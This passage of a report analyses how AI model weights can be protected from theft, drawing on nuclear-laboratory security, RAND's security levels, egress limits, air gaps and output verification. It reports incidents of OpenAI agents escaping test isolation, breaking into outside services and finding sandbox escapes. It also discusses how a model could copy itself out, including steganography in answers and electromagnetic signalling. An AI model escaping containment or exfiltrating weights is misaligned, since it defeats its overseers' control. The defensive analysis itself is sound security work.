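The date of Venado's move affects how well the weights were protected at first. They may have gone straight into the classified tier if it moved in May, but may have spent up to three months on an unclassified network if it moved in August. The laboratory's May notice is stronger evidence for when the move began because it was written at the time. Keating's August date may be when the model became available for weapon research.

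Scientists at all three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. They only need to send questions to Venado and receive answers, so they have no reason to open the weight files. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

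Neither Keating nor the laboratory's 2025 announcements gave the number of users. A later headline on Los Alamos National Laboratory's *HPC Systems* page marks one year of the partnership and reports increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. The laboratory seems to use that phrase for AI in general. The plural suggests that by then Venado may have been running other models besides o3, the only one the laboratory named in August 2025.

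The planned work includes studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might help design an explosive that would not go off when dropped, or weapon parts that are cheaper to make. Most of these are statements of intent. Outsiders will struggle to judge how useful the model has been for weapon work, because many of the results will be classified.

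Moving Venado also cut off some unclassified projects. Los Alamos plans two new machines, Mission and Vision, designed for AI. Keating reported that one is for weapon research and the other for less sensitive science. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both with Nvidia chips.

### Who controls the Los Alamos copy

The public accounts do not identify who can read the weight files. A system administrator can usually read any file on a machine, unless the file is encrypted and someone else controls the key. Keating did not report whether OpenAI had encrypted the weights, or whether the laboratory's staff could open them directly. If staff can, the protection depends on controlling who has access to the files and who can attach a drive, and those controls failed in the Lee and Quintana cases.

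OpenAI and Los Alamos have also not explained how new versions arrive. A new model usually has new weights, so OpenAI could send another briefcase each time. A one-way link like Livermore's could carry the files instead, since that system has a capacity of 1 terabyte. Getting the old drives back would be harder, because a drive may contain classified data once someone connects it to a classified machine.

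It is also unclear whether a copy of the weights could leave Venado with permission. Livermore's transfer rules would forbid it, because they require classifiers to reject any outgoing binary file. Los Alamos has not published equally detailed rules.

Keating described the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI at the laboratory, but did not report whether anyone had trained o3 on them. A model's weights stay the same if it only reads a classified document while answering a question. Training the model on that document changes the weights, and someone may be able to recover parts of the document from them. The new weights could then count as Restricted Data, and OpenAI could not take them back even though it made the original model.

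Even on the classified network, the model does not have access to all of the laboratory's secrets. Grider showed Keating a robotic tape library with nuclear data so sensitive that Los Alamos keeps it on physical media instead of an accessible network.

OpenAI has less control over o3 on Venado than on its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw a model. On Venado, it depends on Los Alamos to protect the weights and follow any agreed limits on their use. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety, but it did not say whether they could stop a use they objected to.

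### The classified part of the Genesis Mission

More models are likely to enter the classified tier through the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. Keating called it a $320 million initiative, but Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, put it at $5 billion in July 2026. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 of its projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Much of that research can take place on unclassified machines.

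Less is public about the classified part. NNSA plans to run its first Genesis work in the cloud for Secret Restricted Data that it set up with Amazon Web Services. Its announcement of the plan does not name the models. If the work uses a company's private model, the weights would be in an environment that several NNSA sites share, and Amazon might help protect them.

NNSA has already used AI in engineering under the programme. In June 2026 it announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight-test vehicle it developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to shorten the time between design and testing (NNSA, 2026).

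### Copies outside the government

OpenAI has other copies of o3 besides the one at Los Alamos, and a thief needs only the least protected one. This is a major difference from weapon designs. The files that Lee collected had previously existed only at Los Alamos and Livermore, so the government controlled every place that held them. Model weights start at a private company, which may also need copies in many data centres to serve its customers.

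*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that although classified weapon systems remain on air-gapped networks, AI training, data preparation and shared cloud tools often run in less restricted places. Wentz argues that as the laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target the AI companies that work with them, and could steal valuable data without breaching NNSA.

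Wentz also warns that a government might mistake commercial espionage for preparation to attack nuclear systems. If a foreign group broke into an unclassified laboratory server to steal an AI model, and the server also held nuclear research data, US officials might respond much more forcefully than to an ordinary theft from a company. That could deter some attackers, but could also turn a theft into an international crisis.

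The concern about mixed environments applies more to the laboratories' unclassified AI projects than to Venado, which is on a classified network. Wentz gives no example of anyone stealing a model from a laboratory. His point about partners is stronger because it follows from the number of copies, and it means that the security of weights depends heavily on what companies do in their own data centres.

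### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for judging those protections comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
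|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

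The attacker's assumed budget rises tenfold from the third level to the fourth, then a hundredfold from the fourth to the fifth. An attacker at the fifth level may also have unpublished hacking techniques and access that its government has built up over decades. It could recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before the company receives it. A company that has stopped every criminal group so far therefore has little evidence that it could stop such an attacker.

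Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level was out of companies' reach in 2024. They expected it to take years of development, and probably help from the government's security agencies. They recommended starting early on three projects:

- completely isolated networks for training and research, where staff need the most direct access to the weights;
- physical limits on how fast data can leave any network that holds weights;
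- hardware that stores the weights and answers questions with them, but never releases them.

The last idea copies a device that banks use to protect cryptographic keys. A bank's computer sends the device a message to sign, and the device returns the signature without revealing the key. A version for model weights would return the model's answers without revealing the weights. It would be harder to build, because a key is a few hundred bytes at most, while a large model may need many chips working together.

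The three measures also solve different problems. An isolated network suits researchers better than a sealed device, because they need to change weights and examine them closely. Customers need only answers, but they are on the internet, so the company would need sealed hardware and strict limits on outgoing data to serve them. The SL5 Task Force has since worked on a detailed standard for the fifth level.

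### Data centres built like intelligence facilities

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed going much further towards the laboratories' arrangement. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called for air-gapped data centres with physical security like that of the most secure military bases. Researchers would have security clearances and work in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings approved by the US government for handling intelligence, with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping.

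Aschenbrenner expected advanced AI to become so important to national power that China would make stealing it a top priority, and he thought ordinary company security could not prevent the theft. If he is right, companies need to prepare well before they train such a model, because they can't build a secure data centre or vet thousands of people in a few weeks.

The drawbacks are also large. AI companies hire many foreign citizens, and requiring security clearances would exclude most of them. Los Alamos had faced the same conflict over foreign scientists on its unclassified network. Researchers working on an air-gapped network would lose easy access to outside software and online services.

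CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and the defence contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's commercial AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). The service is for US intelligence and defence users. Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to do their own research in such places, which would affect far more people and slow down more work.

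### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic adopted one of RAND's recommendations in May 2025. As part of stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model, it announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held model weights. Its software would also look for unusual outgoing traffic and block it. Anthropic did not say what the limits were, but it expected to lower them over time until even an intruder with deep access would find it very hard to copy a whole model unnoticed.

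Egress limits work because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Copying 1 terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take a thief about 2 hours and 13 minutes at 1 gigabit a second, just over nine days at 10 megabits a second, and about three months at 1 megabit a second. The longer the copying takes, the more time security staff have to notice it.

The fewer people use the model, the lower the limit can be. If 3,000 researchers each receive 5,000 characters of text a day, the system needs to send out only about 15 megabytes a day, and copying the weights at that rate would take around 183 years. A public service that sends the same amount to each of 100 million people must release half a terabyte a day, enough to copy the weights out in two days. The company can reduce the risk by dividing the service among many data centres and limiting each one separately. With 100 data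 centres, stealing the weights from any one of them would take 200 days, but the company would have 100 copies to guard.

A thief could also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality. Halving the file's size would halve the transfer time. The limit applies only to network traffic, so someone could still carry the weights out on a drive, which is how the o3 weights reached Los Alamos.

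The approach gives almost no protection to small secrets. An employee could describe an important training method in a few pages, just as Harold Smith put highly classified information into an e-mail in 2007. A competitor with enough computing power might find that description almost as useful as the weights.

OpenAI has also adopted stricter network rules. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company kept some of its proprietary technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. A company can combine these rules, which restrict where data can go, with limits like Anthropic's on how much data can be sent.

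### OpenAI's offline copy of the web

A company may also need to isolate a model during training. Many models now learn by carrying out tasks on a computer, so they can run programs and, if the company allows it, use the internet. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another and broke into outside systems. In a separate failure that year, a configuration error gave an OpenAI model in training limited internet access.

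On October 23, 2026, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes stronger containment for training and testing its most advanced models. OpenAI described this as building "an offline world". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reported that the models no longer use the live internet during training and instead work with a stored copy of web content. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the change to a series of incidents.

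In principle, a stored copy of the web lets a model practice research without access to the live internet. Suppose a model is learning to research the history of a bridge. When it requests a web page, a server inside the training environment returns a saved version, so the request never leaves that environment. If nobody has saved the page, the model gets an error.

This removes a way to send data out as well as a source of information. A request for a web page can carry data in the address, so a model that could only read websites might still send messages out. Sandia recognised the same problem in the 1990s, when it considered letting people on its classified network choose files from an unclassified one.

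The pages in the stored copy go out of date, and a model cannot use them to practise on a live service that responds to its actions. But researchers can give every version of a model the same pages, which makes results easier to compare.

OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to confine whatever runs inside them. They also found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The results suggest that OpenAI could not have found all the weaknesses by checking its design on paper. OpenAI wrote that it was resuming training with stronger defences.

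Virtual machines often share hardware, and software keeps them apart, so they resemble the old Los Alamos partitions more than the separate networks that replaced those partitions. Putting each group of tasks on physically separate machines would be safer, but would cost more and make scarce AI chips harder to share.

Offline training also does not put the weights in an air-gapped network. In such training, the model usually runs on one set of computers and its commands run on another. A company can disconnect the second set from the internet while staff still manage the first from ordinary office networks. That would contain the model's actions but leave the weights exposed to someone who stole an employee's account.

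The isolation covers only part of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes using sandboxes, or confined environments, during research. Once OpenAI's own staff begin to use a model, the company relies on testing the model's behaviour and monitoring it closely. After public release, when the model is answering questions over the internet, the company must also guard against misuse by customers.

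## Which laboratory controls would protect model weights

An AI company could copy six controls from the weapons laboratories: physically separate networks, one-way links for incoming files, human review of outgoing files, removal of drives and ports, staff vetting, and limits on what cleared staff can reach. These controls guard against different threats. An outside attacker or an employee might steal the weights, a careless user might expose them by accident, and a capable model might try to send out a copy of itself.

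The controls also have to suit how the company uses the model. During training, a large group of computers repeatedly adjusts the weights. In internal research, employees and AI agents query the finished model and study how it works. When the company offers the model to the public, it answers customers over the internet.

| Control | Main threats it meets | Training | Research inside the company | Public service |
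|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Outside attackers, the model itself | Works, most easily at one site | Works, but slows staff down | Does not work |
| One-way input | Outside attackers, careless users | Works for data and software | Works if answers have another way out | Works only for updates |
| Human review of output | Careless users | Works, because little has to leave | Works for small amounts of text | Does not work |
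| No drives or open ports | Insiders, careless users | Works | Works | Works |
| Vetting | Insiders | Works for a small staff | Works for a minority of staff | Works for operators, not customers |
| Limits on cleared users | Insiders, stolen accounts, careless users | Works | Works | Works |

Controls on drives and permissions, which failed most visibly at Los Alamos, would transfer best to an AI company. The air gap is the hardest control to combine with a public service.

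### Secrets that staff can use without reading

A weapon designer has to read secret information to use it. For example, someone checking whether an old warhead part still fits needs its dimensions. Most employees of an AI company need only a model's answers, and couldn't make sense of the weights if they opened the file. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI companies would not require direct access to a leading model's full weights.

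A company can therefore ban copying almost completely, whereas Los Alamos had to let Wen Ho Lee open the design files he worked on. Weights are also stored in a few very large files, which a company can list and monitor. In 2009, by contrast, Los Alamos did not know how many classified documents were on its network. Staff also cannot memorise a trillion numbers or reveal them accidentally in conversation.

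Output is harder to control because a commercial model has to send its answers to millions of strangers, some of whom may want to steal or imitate it. A classified supercomputer, by contrast, produces results for cleared people, and only some of those results need to leave the classified network.

### How long copying takes

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that model weights might be easier to secure than e-mails or source code because they are so large. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 93 days to copy a model with a trillion weights, which occupies 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight.

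But Brown and Mazeika found, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, that compression designed for theft could shrink weights by a factor of up to 16 with minimal trade-offs. The drive in the table is assumed to write one gigabyte per second.

| Way out | Full copy, 1 terabyte | Compressed copy, 62.5 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Connection at 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5.8 days |
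| Connection at 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| Portable drive | 17 minutes | 1 minute |

The size of model weights helps protect them from theft over a slow connection, but hardly at all from being copied to a drive. Lee spent nearly 40 hours downloading about 0.8 gigabytes. Someone who plugged a modern pocket drive into an open port could copy more than a thousand times as much in 17 minutes.

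If a company wants even the compressed copy to take 93 days to upload, it has to lower the limit to 62,500 bits a second, or about 675 megabytes a day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a later version of the same research, describes strict upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences. It also suggests limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre, to make it harder for a thief to gather the weights on one machine before uploading them.

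### Separate networks and one-way links

Physical separation works best against outside attackers, although the laboratories' public record has too little detail to show how well it works. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists ways around such a barrier, including digital access to air-gapped networks and extra copies of the data in less secure places. The extra copies are probably the bigger problem for a company.

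Separation also helps contain the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test and compromised four services. Security specialists cited afterward in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking skills, and that such tests might need an air gap.

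The laboratories designed their networks to guard against people, so their experience is a poor guide to how well an air gap would contain a model that tries to escape. A model might, for example, persuade somebody to carry a file out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, also raises the possibility that a model could send signals by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. The draft proposes keeping machines that hold weights in shielded racks that weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion.

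Training suits isolation because it needs a lot of data to go in but little to come out until the end. Isolation becomes difficult when one site does not have enough chips or electricity, because computers at different sites then have to exchange large updates to train the model together. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether encrypted long-distance lines can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Under their draft, any transfer too big for the limit on outgoing data would travel on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites.

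A one-way link like Livermore's could bring in training data and software without opening a path for the weights to leave. But an attacker who plants altered text in the training data may be able to teach the model a hidden behaviour, and this attack needs no return path. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and having people review whatever the software flags. They concede that even the best screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

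The link also cannot return answers. A company could use it to send questions to an isolated model, but researchers and customers would need a second path for the replies.

### Reading what comes out

At Livermore, derivative classifiers read each file before it leaves the classified tier. If an AI company checked its model's answers the same way, each reviewer could read 120,000 words a day, at 250 words a minute for eight hours.

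This could work inside the company. If 3,000 researchers each receive 5,000 characters of text a day, 21 reviewers could read all of it, about 2.5 million words. Requiring two people to read every answer would raise the number of reviewers to 42. The arrangement becomes impractical once AI agents do much of the research, because they produce far more text than people do. With a hundred times as much text, two readers per answer would require about 4,200 reviewers, more than the number of researchers.

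A public AI service produces too much text for people to review it all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, a figure quoted in Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think*. Reading that once would take about 833,000 reviewers working every day of the year, and reading it twice would take nearly 1.7 million.

Volumes have grown since then. According to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Alphabet was handling nearly 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day, just through the interface that lets other software use its models. Many of these tokens never appear in an answer. According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, an earlier Google total had the same problem and mostly measured computing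 effort. But even if only 1 percent of the tokens appeared in answers, at three-quarters of a word per token, Alphabet would need about 2.9 million reviewers.

Human readers would also be poor at spotting stolen weights in a model's output. An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, perhaps by choosing between equally natural words, much as a program could hide a message in the last digits of the numbers in a table.

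Software has a better chance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. Another computer can check whether the model would have given a particular answer by running the same model on the same question with the same seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining this kind of check with limits on outgoing data and identity checks on users. It also proposes that the server send out one message for each incoming request, so that an intruder inside could not start a transfer alone.

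*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test of such a check on four models. The check quickly caught attackers who did not know the seed. Some attackers who had the seed could leak a few hundredths of a bit per token, and the check had not caught them after 250 responses.

A model would leak very slowly at 0.03 bits a token. An intruder who controlled all of the roughly 133 billion tokens that OpenAI produced each day in early 2024 could send out 4 billion bits a day. A full terabyte would take 2,000 days, and a copy compressed to a sixteenth of that size would take 125. The check could also use far more than 250 responses to detect the leak. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, roughly the length of a long report, so the check offers little protection for small secrets.

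Human review is still useful for the few files that have to leave a training network, such as performance figures and error logs. Reviewers would mainly look for careless mistakes, which are also what the Livermore staff who review documents for classification are best placed to catch.

### Drives, staff and permissions

The laboratories' known losses, especially Lee's Tape N and Jessica Quintana's memory stick, are the best evidence for controlling drives. The computers that train and run AI models sit in racks, and few people have reason to attach a drive to them. Customers never touch the machines, so a company can lock the racks and disable the ports in all three settings.

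Some drives will still have to move, as they did when OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos in locked briefcases. Encryption can make a stolen drive useless if the key never leaves approved hardware. The weights must be decrypted for the model to run, so the hardware must also protect them during use. Anthropic has published design principles for such a "confidential inference system", which can protect customers' data as well as weights.

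Technology that ties model weights to approved hardware is not ready to replace locks and guards. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the company OPAQUE's public demonstration of one such scheme used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of current AI chips do not promise protection against physical attacks.

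Lee and Quintana both held Q clearances, so vetting does not stop every insider. No one can tell from the public record how many dishonest applicants vetting kept out. Anne Neuberger was chief risk officer at the National Security Agency after Edward Snowden, a contractor there, leaked secret documents in 2013. She told AI Frontiers that the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats". The agency began to monitor staff for unusual behaviour and to require two people to approve high-risk tasks.

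A private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as the government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, with a questionnaire modelled on the one for government clearances. People in the most sensitive jobs would also have interviews and a new check every 13 months. Their draft leaves open whether this would be enough against the most capable states, or whether companies would need the government's help. Vetting employees also doesn't protect against a model that tries to copy itself.

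Limiting what cleared people can access would give model weights some protection. GAO found in 2009 that Los Alamos gave users of its classified network more access than they needed. Weights are easier to restrict than thousands of unmarked documents, because a company can let only a few approved programs open the files and require two people to authorise any copy. An intruder with an ordinary employee's password could then access only what that employee could.

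System administrators are harder to restrict, as the Quintana case showed. If a company restricts its researchers but lets one administrator change the permissions, that administrator can still expose the weights.

### Imitations and ideas

A competitor can benefit from a model without taking its weights by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with o1 to build its R1 model. Distillation requires only an account, so a network boundary does not prevent it. A company can check customers' identities and limit how much each customer uses the model, but the competitor can open more accounts.

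Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. This is closer to real theft than distillation is, and a company can make it harder by returning less detailed information with each answer. Distillation is more difficult to prevent because it uses the answers themselves, which the customer has paid for.

The methods for training a model are another target. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found that weights can be centralised on secure servers, while research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of these advances could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. Even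 if an AI company isolated its weights perfectly, it could lose much of its lead if an employee revealed its methods in a conversation at a conference.

### The case for copying the laboratories

Nevo argued for isolation in the interview with AI Frontiers on the grounds that nobody knows how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract its weights. Engineers have decades of experience with devices that guard cryptographic keys, but no comparable experience protecting AI models. Removing the connection protects the weights even if the software has undiscovered flaws. The laboratories have shown that thousands of people can do advanced computing on isolated machines.

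FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centres that train leading models as holding an unprecedented concentration of value in their weights, algorithms and training data. This gives capable states a strong reason to attack them.

The main objection to isolation is that it protects only the copy of the weights on the isolated network. A company that trains a model there and then offers it to the public has delayed the weights' exposure to theft. The delay is still useful, because the company can use the model for its own research in the meantime and a thief gains less from a model that will soon be outdated.

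Official guidance so far points towards selective isolation. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) applies experience from supercomputing centres to AI. Its advice on protecting training data, as quoted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, includes encryption, strict access controls, monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and "sometimes physical air-gapping".

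### The case against

**Slower research.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for research ideas to reshape how a company works, with isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Nevo replies that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. This is convincing if the company wants to protect only its weights, but if it also wants to protect its ideas, the restrictions have to apply to everyone who knows those ideas.

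Laboratory-style controls could drive away or exclude many AI researchers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. By some measures, nearly half of the leading AI researchers are originally from China, and background checks on many of them might be impossible to complete. A company could let these researchers query the model without giving them access to its weights, though this would not work for anyone whose job is to train the model. Los Alamos made a similar compromise when it moved its foreign scientists to a separate network instead of dismissing them.

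Another objection is cost, and Fred Upton accused the laboratories themselves of raising it. Some of the cost is staff. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes at least nine employees working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. The laboratories' experience supports this, because their delay in removing classified disks probably cost them far more than removing them promptly would have.

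**Late software fixes.** F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* warns that when lists of known attacks stop updating, defences become "progressively blind" to new threats. F5 has an interest in this warning because it sells security products, but the 2013 audit at Los Alamos found weaknesses that fixes from 2008 would have closed. An air gap need not cause delays that long. Livermore's one-way link delivers files within 15 minutes, though somebody still has to test and install the fixes. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) instead proposes stripping out unnecessary features and keeping the remaining software unchanged. That leaves fewer flaws to repair, though an AI model may find the remaining ones quickly.

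### An isolated core with a measured channel

Most of these objections are weaker against a mixed design, in which a company isolates the machines that hold the weights and passes questions and answers through a narrow channel. The most detailed public version of this design is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The task force wants companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

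The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to any other network, where staff work and AI agents run experiments. The inner layer is a set of "weight enclaves", the only places where a program can open the weights of the most sensitive models. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls every computer inside.

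Suppose a researcher wants to find out which part of a model makes it refuse certain requests.

1. The researcher writes an analysis program on the outer network and tries it on a less sensitive model.
2. The company tests and approves the program, then adds a cryptographic signature. The enclave runs only signed programs, and nobody can type in new code there.
3. The program examines the weights and reduces billions of measurements to a short table.
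4. The table leaves the enclave through the limited channel.

The researcher never handles the weights. If the program has a mistake, the researcher has to go back to the first step, so work that would take an afternoon on an ordinary computer might take days. As at Livermore, programs go in and small results come out, but the main safeguard is a device that counts the data instead of a person who reads it.

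For research inside a company, a daily limit on outgoing data could slow the theft of a model without hindering researchers. At 675 megabytes a day, a terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy even when compressed, yet the limit is 45 times what the 3,000 researchers in the earlier example need. AI agents could use up that allowance. To save data, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or sending out only the outline of an experiment for a less capable model to carry out.

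Enclaves at different sites cannot connect directly, so the design would still depend on staff carrying the weights between them on encrypted drives. Given the laboratories' losses, a company should send at least two people on every trip.

The outer network also has no parts that outsiders can reach, because Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for companies whose models do much of their own research. They expect a growing share of these models' value to come from use inside the company.

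RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes a little further towards serving customers. It proposes isolated centres that run finished models, with one-way links and strict divisions between their parts, and argues that companies could build them now with proven technology. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, but accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for general use. Comer and Young, working on a similar problem, chose a centre for users who could tolerate delays and interruptions. Most chatbot users would not accept an answer that arrives an hour late.

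Limiting how much data can leave the network protects model weights much less when the model serves a large number of users. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would, on its own, delay a thief by about a day. Compressing the text before it leaves would let the company lower the limit.

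One reader of the post objected that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A careful thief would use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods. If that were a fifth of normal traffic, or 200 gigabytes a day, copying the full weights would take five days, and copying a compressed version would take about seven and a half hours. Checking answers against the model and dividing the service among many sites would slow the thief further.

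A company could keep its most capable model in the isolated core and offer the public a weaker one. To sell the stronger model, it would have to put copies on servers that accept requests from the internet, and those copies would have only the public service's protections.
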